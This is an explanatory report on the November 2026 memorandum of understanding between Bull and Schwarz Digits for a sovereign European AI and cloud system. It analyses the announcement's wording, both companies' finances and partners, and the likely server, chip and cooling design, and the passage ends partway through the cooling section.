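# The Bull and Schwarz Digits plan for a Franco-German sovereign AI and cloud system

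## What did Bull and Schwarz Digits announce?

On 3 November 2026, Bull and Schwarz Digits announced that they intend to build AI and cloud infrastructure together and keep it under European control. Bull makes supercomputers and belongs to the French state. Schwarz Digits is the IT division of the Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland. The companies signed a memorandum of understanding (MoU), which states what the parties intend to do but usually doesn't bind them to orders or payments. The combined system does not exist yet, but Bull would supply its servers and AI software, and Schwarz Digits would supply its cloud service, STACKIT.

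Stan (2026) reported in *Bull and Schwarz Digits plan a sovereign European AI and cloud stack* that the companies made the announcement in Berlin, at the German government's 2026 Digital Summit. The French and German governments had published a common position in June, the *Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty* (German digital ministry [BMDS], 2026). However, neither government appears as a party to the companies' memorandum of understanding, and the companies mention no public money.

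### Cloud, sovereign cloud and memorandum

Cloud computing means renting processors, storage and software over a network from a company that runs them in its own data centres. Customers pay for what they use. For AI, renting is often the only practical option, because the hardware is expensive and most organisations could not keep it in use all day.

Bull and Schwarz Digits say they want European organisations to develop AI, deploy it and scale it up, which requires computing both to train models and to run them. In training, a developer runs a model over large amounts of data and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. This can occupy thousands of accelerators (the chips, usually GPUs, that do most of the arithmetic) for weeks. The finished model then answers requests, which are small but arrive constantly. Training a large model requires accelerators that work closely together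 on one task, whereas an operator can spread requests over many separate machines. The companies do not say which of the two jobs they would size the system for.

A sovereign cloud is a cloud whose data, operation and legal control are meant to stay within a chosen jurisdiction, here the EU. A provider can meet one of these conditions without the others. For example, an American company can store a German hospital's records in Frankfurt while its engineers in another country administer the machines and a US court retains power over the company. Kelly (2026), in *Bull and Schwarz Digits are teaming up to create a “Franco-German foundation”*, writes that STACKIT's service stores and processes all data within Europe. When the Bulgarian software company Sirma put its AI platform on the service, STACKIT guaranteed that the data would remain under European jurisdiction, in data centres in Germany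 and Austria. In the November announcement, the two partners say they will meet all three conditions by keeping sensitive data, infrastructure and operations under European jurisdiction and control.

A memorandum of understanding (MoU) comes early in a commercial deal. The two companies write down the subject and the division of labour, then negotiate. If a purchase contract follows, it fixes the quantities, prices, delivery dates and penalties that the MoU leaves open. Until then, either side can normally withdraw. Some MoUs do contain a few binding clauses, typically on confidentiality or a period of exclusive talks, and a court would look at the document's wording rather than its title. Bull and Schwarz Digits issued press releases about their MoU but did not publish the MoU itself, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has such clauses. The French trade press read it cautiously. Le Monde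 Informatique's *Bull et Schwarz Digits s'allient pour développer un cloud souverain européen* calls it a preliminary agreement for a cooperation that the partners have yet to formalise.

The November announcement has none of the specific terms found in Bull's other 2026 deals. In August, Bull announced that EuroHPC, the EU's joint body for buying supercomputers, and a consortium called the LUMI AI Factory had selected it to supply a €387.8 million AI supercomputer in Finland (24matins, *Bull livrera LUMI-AI, un supercalculateur européen en Finlande de 387,8 millions d'euros*, 2026). The terms of a smaller Swedish order are more detailed. According to NAISS's *Bull to deliver AI-optimised supercomputer for Mimer AI Factory*, that contract is worth about €30 million, including delivery, installation and maintenance. Sweden and EuroHPC each pay half, and each will allocate half of the machine's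 resources. Datacentre Solutions' *Bull announces AI infrastructure contract for Mimer AI Factory in Sweden* adds that the contract covers a BullSequana XH3500 system and that Bull will provide training courses for staff and users.

### The announcement, item by item

The companies issued their announcement in at least three languages. The full German version is available from an Austrian press release distributor as APA-OTS's *Bull und Schwarz Digits* (2026), and the full French version as Begeek's *Bull et Schwarz Digits, une alliance franco-allemande pour la souveraineté numérique* (2026). Both versions list the shared architecture, the servers and the AI software as "first initiatives", and jointly designed servers, SAP, large computing projects and quantum computing as possible later steps.

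The largest and vaguest item is a "sovereign AI architecture", a combination of servers, cloud and software that the partners want to create so that organisations can run AI at large scale in Europe. Schwarz Digits would contribute STACKIT, and Bull would contribute its knowledge of AI and of high-performance computing (HPC), the use of many tightly connected processors on one large calculation. The French and German texts describe the system's scope in different terms. In French it extends from the servers to the software platform and "application environments". In German it ends with "integrated system solutions", which could mean the same thing or complete machines delivered ready to run.

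The servers would come from Bull's factory in Angers, in western France. Stan notes that the plant already produces rack-scale AI systems, which are cabinets of servers designed and cooled as one machine, and that the new servers would use Bull's existing direct liquid cooling technology. No order for the planned system's servers, from Schwarz Digits or anyone else, has been made public.

The third of the first initiatives is the most concrete. The partners will offer the BullSequana AI platform, Bull's software for building and running AI applications, on the STACKIT Marketplace, the online catalogue from which STACKIT's customers pick software. Bull is already due to install the same platform on the Swedish machine. Neither the German nor the French text links the listing to the new servers, and STACKIT has run without them since 2018, so the platform could be listed well before any servers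 are built in Angers. The companies give no date, saying only that the listing will speed up the platform's availability to businesses and public bodies.

The partners plan to design servers together at a later stage, using the standards of the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry body that publishes open designs for servers, racks and power supply. Buyers of OCP equipment can in principle get compatible parts from several manufacturers. The companies do not explain how these machines would relate to the servers from Angers in the first stage. Perhaps Bull would begin with models it already sells and later replace them with the joint designs.

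SAP RISE is a package from SAP, the German maker of the software in which many large companies keep their accounts, orders and stock. It moves that software from a company's own computers into a cloud. Schwarz Digits had already launched RISE with SAP on STACKIT on 8 September 2026, eight weeks before the MoU. Bull's role is unclear. Presumably Bull servers would carry some of the SAP work, or companies would connect Bull's AI software to their SAP data, but neither version of the release confirms this.

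The announcement gives no names, customers or sites for the large HPC projects. Bull wins such work without Schwarz Digits. In October, the German climate computing centre DKRZ ordered its next supercomputer from Bull (*BULL liefert neues HPC-System für die Klimaforschung am DKRZ*, 2026). A joint project would presumably involve renting out supercomputer time through STACKIT or placing a machine in one of its data centres, but this is a guess.

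Quantum computing is the last and weakest item, since Bull and Schwarz Digits have agreed only to explore whether they could integrate it together. Quantum computers use the physics of very small systems to attempt certain calculations that ordinary computers can't handle, and they remain largely experimental. In June, Bull (2026) announced a partnership with Alice & Bob, a quantum computing specialist, to bring quantum computers into HPC.

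### Three languages, three degrees of promise

Anyone who reads only one language version of the announcement will get a slightly wrong idea of how settled the plan is. In the English version, Bull (2026) and Schwarz Digits "announce a memorandum of understanding". In the German and French versions, they announce that they have signed one. The German term is *Absichtserklärung*, a declaration of intent, which describes the document exactly. The French term is *accord*, an agreement, followed by the English term in brackets, and a French reader could easily take that for a deal.

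The German and French versions differ most sharply on the servers. The German reads "Die Server werden im Bull-Werk in Angers gefertigt", which can mean that the servers are made or will be made at the Bull plant in Angers, since German often uses the present tense for the future. In the French, the servers "s'appuieraient" (would rely) on Bull's European manufacturing capacity, with its Angers factory. This conditional is unlikely to be a mistake, because the next sentence also uses it, stating that the servers "would benefit" from Bull's cooling expertise. In a company's own press release, the conditional usually means that something else has to happen first, most likely an order in this case.

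News reports repeat the split between tentative and definite wording about Angers. Stan writes that servers "would be built" there, and Le Monde Informatique writes that Bull *could* use the site, while Kelly writes that manufacturing "will be led" from there.

The French text makes stronger promises than the German about the shared architecture and SAP, so the German text is not consistently the stronger of the two. In German, the partners "planen" (plan) to develop the architecture, while in French they "développeront" (will develop) it. On SAP, the German text says the cooperation "soll" (is meant to) advance the integration, while the French says it "permettra" (will make possible) this. The two companies put their names to both texts on the same day, so these differences more plausibly come from drafting and translation than from different levels of commitment. Where the versions disagree,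 the weaker verb is safer to rely on because both texts support at least that much.

| Item | German wording | French wording | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The MoU | "Unterzeichnung einer Absichtserklärung" (signing of a declaration of intent) | "signature d'un accord" (signing of an agreement) | Firm: signed |
| Shared AI architecture | "planen" (plan) | "développeront" (will develop) | Intended |
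| Servers from Angers | "werden … gefertigt" (are or will be made) | "s'appuieraient" (would rely on) | Intended; the factory exists |
| BullSequana AI platform on the STACKIT Marketplace | "wird … beschleunigen" (will speed up availability) | "accélérera" (will speed up) | Intended, in definite terms; no date |
| Joint OCP servers | "planen" (plan) | "entendent" (intend) | Intended |
| SAP RISE integration | "soll … vorantreiben" (is meant to advance) | "permettra" (will make possible) | Intended; RISE already runs on STACKIT |
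| Large HPC projects | "soll … vorantreiben" (is meant to advance) | "mener à bien" (carry through) | Intended; no project named |
| Quantum computing | "ausloten" (sound out) | "explorer" (explore) | Explored only |

Only the first row describes something the partners have already done together. Several other rows rely on products that one of the partners already sells, which makes the plan more credible than a proposal from two newcomers would be, but those rows still describe intentions rather than orders.

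### The "Franco-German foundation"

According to Kelly's headline, the two companies are teaming up to create a "Franco-German foundation" for sovereign AI. The plan does not include a legal foundation with money and a board, though the word could mean that in English.

Bernie Wagner, the chief revenue officer of Schwarz Digits, said the alliance with Bull "establishes a robust Franco-German foundation for enterprise AI", according to *Bull and Schwarz Digits team up on European sovereign cloud services* (2026), a reprint of Kelly's article. "Foundation" here means a basis, not an organisation. His word is *Grundlage* in the German text and *bases* in the French, whereas a legal foundation would be a *Stiftung* or a *fondation*. *Grundlage* appears four times in the German text, once in a heading about the "physical" basis of European sovereignty, and never refers to an organisation.

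Bull and Schwarz Digits remain separate companies and call their relationship an "alliance", a word with no fixed legal meaning. APA-OTS included "Joint Venture", the usual term for a business that two firms own together, in its keywords for the German release, but nothing in the release supports that label.

### What the companies left out

Neither full text includes a price, budget or investment figure for the joint plan, so it is unclear who would pay whom. Schwarz Digits might buy servers from Bull, install them in its own data centres and rent them out. Or the two companies might sell complete systems to customers who want the machines on their own premises. Schwarz Digits would bear the risk of the machines going unused in the first model, and the customer would bear it in the second. Emmanuel Le Roux, Bull's chief executive, speaks of giving organisations capabilities "they can deploy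 and control", which could fit either model.

The companies also give no figure for capacity, whether in accelerators, megawatts of power or computing speed, and they name no data centre. They repeatedly use the term "large-scale", which could describe a few cabinets of servers or a site that draws as much power as a town. They give no timetable, and no date for a first server, the Marketplace listing or a binding contract.

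In their releases, the companies promise European manufacturing of the servers and European-designed software, but they do not name a chip supplier or state where the processors come from. This is probably the most important gap for a project whose selling point is European control. Accelerators usually make up the largest part of the cost of an AI server, and a server assembled in Angers may still depend on a chip from another continent.

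The agreement between Bull and Schwarz Digits also names no first customer. It describes the customers only as European organisations in "regulated and strategic" sectors. In July, Schwarz Digits signed a memorandum with Bosch Mobility, the car-technology business of the German group Bosch. That memorandum also sets out only a plan, but STACKIT's *A Strong Signal for Europe* (2026) identifies Bosch Mobility as the company that intends to use the cloud.

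The releases do not mention exclusivity, but the conduct of both companies suggests that there is no exclusivity clause, or at most a narrow one. On 21 October, less than two weeks before the Berlin announcement, Bull (2026) disclosed another MoU, with the Czech company České Radiokomunikace, to build an AI "gigafactory" (a very large AI computing centre) for Central and Eastern Europe. A day later, Schwarz Digits announced a strategic partnership with the Japanese computer maker Fujitsu and its affiliate Fsas Technologies. Schwarz Digits' *Archive Press Information* describes the partnership as covering sovereign cloud, computing and infrastructure, with STACKIT as one component of a broader approach. That scope overlaps a good deal with what Bull is to provide.

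The same goes for software. Schwarz Digits' home page, *Digitale Souveränität für Europa*, promotes an AI offering from Cohere and Aleph Alpha, and Sirma's AI platform was also to run on STACKIT. Bull's platform would therefore have competitors in the same catalogue. Le Roux places the agreement "alongside other initiatives and ecosystems" in which Bull takes part across Europe. This openness may well benefit customers, since it gives them more than one supplier to choose from. It also means that either partner could pursue much of its strategy if the other dropped out.

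### Since the announcement

News searches up to early December 2026 found no contract, server order or named customer under the MoU, no further joint statement from the two companies, and no announced launch date for the Marketplace listing. This is weak evidence of trouble, because a month is a short time to negotiate such a purchase, and the partners could be negotiating, or even placing small orders, without telling the press.

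## Who are the two companies, and what does each stand to gain?

No contract is public yet, so the best guide to whether one will follow is what each company would gain from it. Bull is a specialist with revenue of about €720 million a year, and its best-known customers are public research centres and the French defence establishment. Schwarz Digits has about three times that revenue, but most of it appears to come from other companies in the Schwarz Group. Bull seems to want commercial customers, and Schwarz Digits large AI machines. The executives' statements fit this fairly well, though each company has other partners that could meet much of the same need.

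### Bull's return to state ownership

Bull is named after Fredrik Rosing Bull, a Norwegian engineer. A Paris company began making his punched-card machines in 1931 and grew into France's main computer maker. The French state nationalised it in 1982 and privatised it in the 1990s, and the French IT services group Atos bought it in 2014.

Atos later ran into serious financial trouble, and the state intervened again. The two sides signed a share purchase agreement on 31 July 2025, according to StorageNewsletter's *Bull* (2026), an edited version of the company's relaunch announcement. Atos revived the Bull name in early 2026, before the sale closed.

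The French state completed the purchase on 31 March 2026. Parthier's *France takes over legacy brand Bull from Atos* (2026) reports that the state acquired all of Bull's capital in a deal valuing the company at up to €404 million. "Up to" probably means that part of the price depends on later results, which is common in company sales. Bull develops and builds supercomputers, high-performance servers and quantum products, and employs more than 300 data scientists to work on uses of AI. The state did not buy Atos, which continues as an IT services group.

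Parthier describes the purchase as an attempt to stop Bull from being broken up or sold to investors from outside Europe. The worry was partly military, because Bull builds machines for the simulations France has relied on to check that its warheads work since it stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1996. Roland Lescure, the French economy minister, called the deal "a decisive milestone for France's technological sovereignty".

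Bull's revenue rose by 16% from 2024 to 2025, according to Bull (2026), which implies revenue of roughly €620 million in 2024. The company spends 13% of its revenue on research and development, a little over €90 million a year. It has about 3,000 staff in 32 countries, around half of them in France. In April it announced plans to hire 500 more people during 2026, which would increase its workforce by a sixth.

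These are the numbers of a growing company, but Bull publishes no profit figure with them. Even the top valuation of €404 million is only a little over half of one year's revenue, perhaps because margins are thin or because the seller was in trouble and had a weak bargaining position. Bull is small for the role it would play here, and it would struggle to build large numbers of servers at its own risk before customers had ordered them.

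### Bull's machines and their buyers

Bull's strongest achievement is JUPITER, a supercomputer at the Jülich research centre in western Germany. It is an exascale machine, which means it can perform at least a billion billion calculations per second. According to Stan, Bull calls it the most powerful supercomputer in Europe. Bull's systems also took the first three places in the June 2026 edition of the Green500, which ranks supercomputers by energy efficiency. Bull's next exascale machine, Alice Recoque, is under construction in France.

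For a German cloud company, JUPITER is good evidence that Bull can deliver and cool a very large AI-capable machine on a German site. It is much weaker evidence that Bull could run a commercial cloud, because a research centre operates JUPITER and allocates time on it mainly to scientists with approved projects. A commercial cloud has to serve thousands of unrelated customers at once, keep their data separate, bill them by the hour and stay up during repairs, as STACKIT already does.

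The smaller Swedish contract, for the Mimer AI Factory, a centre that gives companies and researchers access to AI computing, is closer to what the partners plan. According to Bull (2026), the €30 million contract runs for five years, and users will get "as-a-service, cloud-style access" to the machine. Its BullSequana AI platform is to include ready-made environments for particular industries, so that a small company can build an AI application without managing the underlying infrastructure. Mimer already supports more than 200 companies, in fields from life sciences to gaming.

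So Bull has sold its servers, AI software and cloud-style access as a package at least once. The buyer was a public body, so the contract doesn't show that companies would pay commercial prices for the same package. The contract is also small, averaging about €6 million a year over five years, which is less than 1% of Bull's revenue.

Bull does not publish a breakdown of its revenue by type of customer, but its known contracts suggest that it relies heavily on the public sector. They include JUPITER, Mimer, the German climate computing centre and the LUMI AI supercomputer in Finland. StorageNewsletter reports that Bull also supplies the defence and energy sectors and holds leading positions in Latin America and India. Parthier reports that market observers see Bull as a niche player that lacks the sales volume of the global manufacturers but is hard to replace in specialised projects where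 a state wants control.

Business of this kind is irregular. The Finnish order alone equals more than half of Bull's 2025 revenue, and orders of that size come when a government or the EU decides to fund one. The main thing Bull could gain from Schwarz Digits is steadier work, if the cloud company expands every year and buys Bull's servers each time.

### The supermarket group behind STACKIT

Schwarz Digits is the IT division of the Schwarz Group, one of the largest retailers in the world. The group had revenue of €185.6 billion in the 2025 financial year and employed 604,000 people, according to its *Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Lidl's shops brought in €140.2 billion of that revenue and Kaufland's €36.7 billion. The group also includes a recycling business and food factories.

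Dieter Schwarz built the group by turning his father's wholesale business into an international chain. It is not listed on the stock market. A charitable foundation named after him owns nearly all of the capital, while a separate trust company holds the voting rights. No outside shareholders can press the group to drop STACKIT, which loses a lot of money.

Schwarz Group set up Schwarz Digits as a separate division in September 2023, combining its cloud services, cybersecurity, e-commerce and retail advertising. The division started with 7,500 employees, according to Schwarz Digits' *New Division in Schwarz Group* (2023). In 2026, Schwarz Digits brought its units together under a single brand, saying at the time that it aimed to serve both the group and the external market.

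The leadership of Schwarz Digits changed shortly before the MoU. Christian Müller and Rolf Schumann had run the division together since its foundation. On 10 July 2026, Müller became sole chief executive and Schumann left with immediate effect by mutual agreement, according to Schwarz Group's *Christian Müller, Co-CEO of Schwarz Digits, Assumes Overall Responsibility* (2026). The group presented this as a continuation of the same strategy. Later that month, Müller told the news agency dpa-AFX that the division was here to stay and wanted to grow strongly in the coming years (*Schwarz-Digits-Chef rechnet mit kräftigem Wachstum*, 2026).

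### STACKIT's move to outside customers

STACKIT began as a tool for the group's supermarkets. The group started building the cloud platform in 2018, at first to solve a practical problem of its own, according to Industriemagazin's *Lidl, Kaufland, Cloud*. Kelly says it opened to outside customers in 2022. STACKIT is usually compared with Amazon, which was also a retailer before it sold computing, but it entered the market about sixteen years after Amazon's cloud. Industriemagazin calls the group's bet large, and harder than it looked at the start.

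The public sector is one of the main targets. Schwarz Digits (2026) lists three recent deals in its newsroom:

- GovTech Deutschland, which connects German public authorities with technology suppliers, has included STACKIT in the cloud portfolio of a framework contract worth €250 million.
- A consortium that includes Schwarz Digits is among the winners of the German digital ministry's AI platform. The IT services company SVA leads it, and the software company Codesphere is the third member.
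- The Dutch telecoms company KPN and Schwarz Digits are introducing a European sovereign cloud for the Netherlands.

The €250 million figure is for a framework contract, which fixes the terms on which authorities can order and usually sets a ceiling for all suppliers and services together. STACKIT's income from it depends on what the authorities order, and could be a small part of the total. Schwarz Digits gives no value for the other two deals in that list. The ministry's AI platform also has several winners, who would share even a large budget.

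According to Schwarz Digits' *Newest Press Releases*, in October 2026 STACKIT became the first approved provider in the partner programme for openDesk, an office software package that a state-owned German centre develops for public administration. Schwarz Digits also works with the Federal Office for Information Security, Germany's cybersecurity authority, on cloud services for government.

The company behind STACKIT also lobbies for this market. Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) records that it spent between €120,001 and €130,000 on lobbying in the year to February 2026. Under the German government's cloud strategy for public administration, authorities are to use several providers, and one of the company's aims is clear requirements and equal terms for all of them, as one would expect from a challenger. The company declared no public grants above €10,000 for that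 year, so the group has funded STACKIT's expansion itself.

### How much comes from outside the group

Schwarz Digits reported revenue of €2.2 billion for the 2025 financial year, up from €1.9 billion. The 2025 figure is a little over 1% of the group's total. *Schwarz Corporate Solutions KG* (2026), the full results release as published by Südostschweiz, attributes the growth mainly to demand for STACKIT from German and European companies, but it does not separate sales within the group from sales to outside customers. The accounts that the individual companies file with the German parliament's lobby register allow a rough estimate of the split.

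The biggest part of Schwarz Digits is Schwarz Digits IT KG, an IT service company formerly called Schwarz IT KG. It runs all the digital infrastructure and software of the Schwarz Group's companies, according to *Christian Müller*, a conference profile of the division's chief executive. Its revenue appears in its audited accounts, *Bestätigungsvermerk des unabhängigen Abschlussprüfers*. Schwarz Digits Cloud, formerly STACKIT GmbH & Co. KG, runs the cloud business and reports its results in *Jahresabschluss zum 28. Februar 2026* (2026). Schwarz Digits KG is the parent of both companies and has its own accounts, also titled *Jahresabschluss zum 28. Februar 2026* (2026).

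| Company | Role | Figures for the year to February 2026 | Sales to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole division | Cloud, IT, cybersecurity, e-commerce, advertising | Revenue €2.2 billion | No split published |
| Schwarz Digits IT KG | IT for the Schwarz Group | Revenue €1,759.5 million; 4,438 staff on average | No split; presumably small |
| Schwarz Digits Cloud | STACKIT | Gross result €69.7 million; net loss €109.4 million | Revenue not disclosed |
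| Schwarz Digits KG | Parent company | Net loss €72.0 million; equity €2,554.8 million | Not applicable |

The IT service company's revenue equals about 80% of the division's total. If nearly all of that revenue comes from the group, as the company's role suggests, the division earns around €440 million from everything else it does. The true figure could be higher or lower because the service company may have some outside customers, and sales between companies in the same division are normally excluded from the division's total.

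Cloud revenue is only part of that remainder. The last full consolidated accounts available, for the year to February 2024, exclude the IT service company's sales and so show the rest of the division. Schwarz Digits KG's *Konzernabschluss und Konzernlagebericht* reports revenue of €323.4 million, of which €215.6 million came from online sales, chiefly the Kaufland marketplace, and only €93.1 million from IT services, some of which went to the group. The same document lists the company's dependence on the economic fortunes of its sister companies as a business risk.

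It is also unclear how much of the growth came from outside demand. The division's revenue rose by about €300 million in 2025, and the IT service company's revenue alone rose by €170 million. The accounts don show whether the supermarkets bought more IT or whether the service company runs part of STACKIT's infrastructure and charges the cloud company for it, in which case some of its growth does come from STACKIT's customers.

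The cloud company's own accounts give a clearer picture of STACKIT. The company publishes a "gross result" instead of revenue, as German law allows some companies to do. This figure, roughly revenue minus the cost of materials and bought-in services, rose from €25.2 million to €69.7 million. The earlier figure covers only about nine months, because the company's first financial year began in May 2024, but the monthly average still more than doubled. Amounts paid or billed before the service was delivered rose from €2.8 million to €33.6 million, which suggests longer or larger contracts.

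STACKIT's losses grew at a similar pace. Staff cost more than the gross result, and the net loss came to €109.4 million. Fast growth with heavy losses is normal for a young cloud provider, since it has to hire engineers and rent capacity before customers arrive. But it means STACKIT can't yet pay for AI servers out of its own income.

The parent company's equity rose from €439 million to €2,555 million within the year despite a loss, so its owners must have put in roughly €2.2 billion. Much of this had not gone into long-term assets by the end of February 2026, when the company held €1.7 billion in current assets (cash and claims due soon). The accounts do not list a purpose for the money, but data centres are the most likely use, given the group's building plans.

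The cloud company that sells STACKIT had only €1.6 million in fixed assets at the end of the year, far too little to own the servers and data centres STACKIT runs on. Other companies in the group must own or lease them. If Schwarz Digits orders servers from Bull, the buyer may therefore be a different company with a much stronger balance sheet.

### What each could give the other

Bull has the machines, the cooling technology and experience installing AI systems on a large scale. Schwarz Digits has a working cloud, a sales force, a growing list of public-sector contracts and a wealthy owner. In theory the two fit well, and they overlap little except in AI software.

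Bull would gain more from a large order than Schwarz Digits would risk by placing one, which should give Schwarz Digits a stronger negotiating position. If Schwarz Digits spent a tenth of its parent company's current assets on Bull servers, Bull would receive about €170 million from a single commercial customer, nearly a quarter of its annual revenue. The same sum would be less than 2% of the more than €10 billion that the Schwarz Group plans to invest in 2026.

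Neither company has publicly said that it lacks anything, so their motives have to be inferred from how their executives describe the deal. In the announcement, Bull's chief executive, Emmanuel Le Roux, said that the two companies want to help organisations adopt AI faster or scale up their corporate IT. Bull's known record is thinnest in corporate IT, and STACKIT's Marketplace would help it most there. Commenting on the Swedish contract in April, Le Roux also described a strategy to expand "across the full spectrum of advanced computing and AI technologies". These statements give decent support to half of the reading, that Bull is trying to sell more than supercomputers.

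Bernie Wagner, the chief revenue officer of Schwarz Digits, said in the text that APA-OTS distributed that European companies need both the most modern computing power and control over their data. STACKIT's selling point has always been control over data. Wagner may think that customers who want the newest AI hardware still go elsewhere, and Bull is supposed to help close that gap. He appears to have a direct interest in closing it, because the lobby register lists a Bernd Wagner among the managing directors of the STACKIT company.

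Schwarz Digits probably doesn't need Bull to manage ordinary servers. It has run a cloud for Lidl and Kaufland for eight years, so it must know a good deal about buying and operating them. The two companies also speak of combining their infrastructure and engineering skills for the OCP servers planned for later, which suggests that both have server expertise. But Schwarz Digits has a much thinner public record on tightly connected AI systems with thousands of accelerators, which Bull has experience with from JUPITER.

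The partnership may also have a political benefit. Bull belongs to the French state, which could make it easier for STACKIT to approach French public bodies. Bull would gain a prominent German partner besides the research centres. Neither company has given this as a reason, but they announced the plan at a German government summit and put "Franco-German" in the announcement's title.

The main argument against a quick, large order is STACKIT's losses. AI servers lose value fast because better chips appear every year or so, and an operator has to rent them out for most of the day to earn back the price. Schwarz Digits would want to see customers before ordering, though they may want to see the machines first. The group is rich enough to buy the servers first and absorb the loss for a few years, as it has already done with the rest of STACKIT.

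### Rival partners

Both companies have kept other options open, some of which compete directly with the plan. On Bull's side, the most awkward are the French cloud providers Scaleway and Outscale, which compete with STACKIT for customers who want a cloud under European law. Executives of both have publicly backed a separate Bull project to manufacture servers in France. BriefGlance's *Europe's AI Power Play*, a secondary source, quotes Scaleway's chief executive, Damien Lucas, as saying that the project brings "a more European alternative to the market". If all three clouds can buy the same machines, Bull's servers would help STACKIT keep up with its French rivals but not get ahead of them.

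Bull would be unwise to favour one cloud over the others, since a hardware maker earns more by selling to all of them. But its owner, the French state, has aims of its own. Bull's announcement of its hiring plan quoted Sébastien Martin, the French industry minister, who praised "a strong industrial vision dedicated to serving France". If a shortage of chips or factory time forced Bull to choose between a French defence order and servers for a German retailer's cloud, the state would probably prefer the defence order. No such conflict has become public so far.

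Bull's closest rival on the German side is Fujitsu. Schwarz Digits announced a partnership with the Japanese company in October. It grew out of earlier joint work in retail, so the two already know each other as supplier and customer. Fujitsu also builds supercomputers and servers, but Bull is European, which is a big advantage for a product marketed as sovereign. Müller has warned that anyone who depends one-sidedly on others in the digital world also depends on their goodwill. By that logic, Schwarz Digits should avoid relying on any single server maker, including Bull.

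Schwarz Digits has a financial interest in a competitor to Bull's AI platform. In April 2026, according to the blog Underside, companies of the Schwarz Group announced €500 million in structured financing as part of a planned combination of the Canadian AI developer Cohere with Germany's Aleph Alpha. That is more than the highest value placed on the whole of Bull in its purchase by the French state. The combination still needed shareholder and regulatory approval at the time. Cohere and Aleph Alpha develop language models and tools for using them in companies and public bodies, which are also the customers Bull's platform is meant for. Cohere's models could run inside Bull's platform, but where a customer needs only one of the two products, the group would have a financial reason to recommend Cohere.

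## How would the planned system work, from the chip to the customer's application?

Bull and Schwarz Digits have published only a sentence or two about each layer of the planned system. Bull already sells AI servers and Schwarz Digits runs a cloud, which gives a fair idea of the rest, but the entries in the right-hand column of the table are still informed guesses.

| Layer | Published by the partners | Inferred from existing products |
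|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | No chip, maker or quantity | Most likely NVIDIA GPUs |
| Servers | Bull servers, linked to its Angers plant | Complete racks, single servers or both |
| Cooling | Direct liquid cooling | Warm water piped close to the chips |
| Cloud | STACKIT | Virtual machines, storage and networks, as now |
| AI software | BullSequana AI platform on the STACKIT Marketplace | Much the same software as for the Mimer AI Factory |
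| Business applications | SAP RISE "integration", without details | Bull hardware for SAP, or AI tools that read SAP data |

### The chips and the links between them

The companies don't name a chip in their public account of the MoU. Bull lists AMD, Intel and NVIDIA among its technology partners, so the choice is open in principle, but the most likely supplier is NVIDIA, the American company that leads the market for AI accelerators. In June 2026, Bull agreed with Foxconn, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, to make AI and cloud hardware in Europe (StorageNewsletter, *Bull and Foxconn Partner to Scale Europe’s Manufacturing Capabilities for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In October, Bull (2026) said the servers made under that agreement would use NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 platform.

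Neither partner has said that STACKIT will get these machines, but traditional cloud providers are among the intended buyers, according to Evertiq (2026). Evertiq also reports that production starts at Foxconn's Czech plant in Pardubice and ends with final assembly and testing in Angers, so "servers from Angers" could mean servers that Foxconn largely builds elsewhere.

The Vera Rubin NVL72 is a good example of a rack-scale system. One cabinet holds 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors (CPUs). The CPUs run the operating system, prepare data and hand out work. The GPUs do the arithmetic, which in an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Those tables hold the model's parameters, the values that training has adjusted. NVIDIA gives these specifications:

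| | One GPU | Whole rack |
|---|---|---|
| Fast memory | 288 GB | 20.7 TB |
| Memory speed | 19.2 TB per second | 1,400 TB per second |
| Links to other GPUs in the rack | 3 TB per second | 216 TB per second |
| Links to the outside network | 0.45 TB per second | 32.4 TB per second |
| Training arithmetic, 4-bit numbers | 35 petaflops | 2,520 petaflops |
| Arithmetic, 16-bit numbers | 4 petaflops | 288 petaflops |
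| Arithmetic, 64-bit numbers | 0.033 petaflops | 2.4 petaflops |

A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second. The speed depends heavily on how precise the numbers are. AI models can use rough 4-bit numbers, while most scientific simulations need 64 bits. NVIDIA's headline figure for the rack is even higher, at 3,600 petaflops, but it applies to answering requests rather than training and assumes that the chip can skip many zeros. Comparing the planned system with a rival requires figures measured at the same precision.

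A GPU's memory speed and size matter as much as its arithmetic speed. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for every token the GPU has to read all the parameters in use. At 19.2 TB per second, a GPU can read its entire memory in 15 milliseconds. Memory size also limits which models fit. A trillion-parameter model stored at half a byte per parameter takes up 500 GB, so it needs at least two of these GPUs. In practice it needs more, because the GPUs also have to store intermediate results for every conversation in progress.

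When a model is spread across several GPUs, they must constantly pass results to each other. Inside the rack, they use NVLink, NVIDIA's own connection. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes the 72 linked GPUs as behaving like a single accelerator. Traffic to other racks travels over InfiniBand or Ethernet networks, which are nearly seven times slower per GPU. The listed speeds combine both directions, so sending 100 GB one way takes about a fifteenth of a second inside the rack and almost half a second outside it. During training, GPUs exchange results after every step, perhaps hundreds of thousands of times, and slow links leave expensive chips idle.

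These figures have already changed. NVIDIA originally gave the link speed as 3.6 TB per second, and Tom's Hardware put the memory speed at 22 TB per second. Comparisons that still use those numbers overstate the rack's speeds by 15 to 20%.

Schwarz Digits might not want whole racks at first. NVIDIA also offers the same GPUs in groups of eight. 2CRSi, which sells such servers, points out in its guide *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell* that an operator can allocate and repair these groups separately and fill a cabinet gradually. Eight GPUs have 2.3 TB of fast memory, enough for most models that companies run today. A full rack makes more sense for training or very large models. Bull and Foxconn plan to sell both single systems and complete racks, so STACKIT could start with the smaller units.

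### Getting the heat out

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. NVIDIA expects a 100-megawatt site to hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which is 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, or 180 kilowatts per rack of 72. That figure includes each rack's share of the site's networking, storage and cooling, so the rack itself draws somewhat less, but still far more than a typical air-cooled rack, which draws perhaps 10 to 20 kilowatts.

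Direct liquid cooling (DLC) removes heat by running liquid through narrow channels in a metal plate on each hot chip. The warmed liquid flows to a heat exchanger, passes its heat to the building's cooling circuit, and returns to the chips. The building's circuit releases the heat outdoors or delivers it to someone who can use it.

The advantage over air follows from a short formula:

*heat removed per second = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise*

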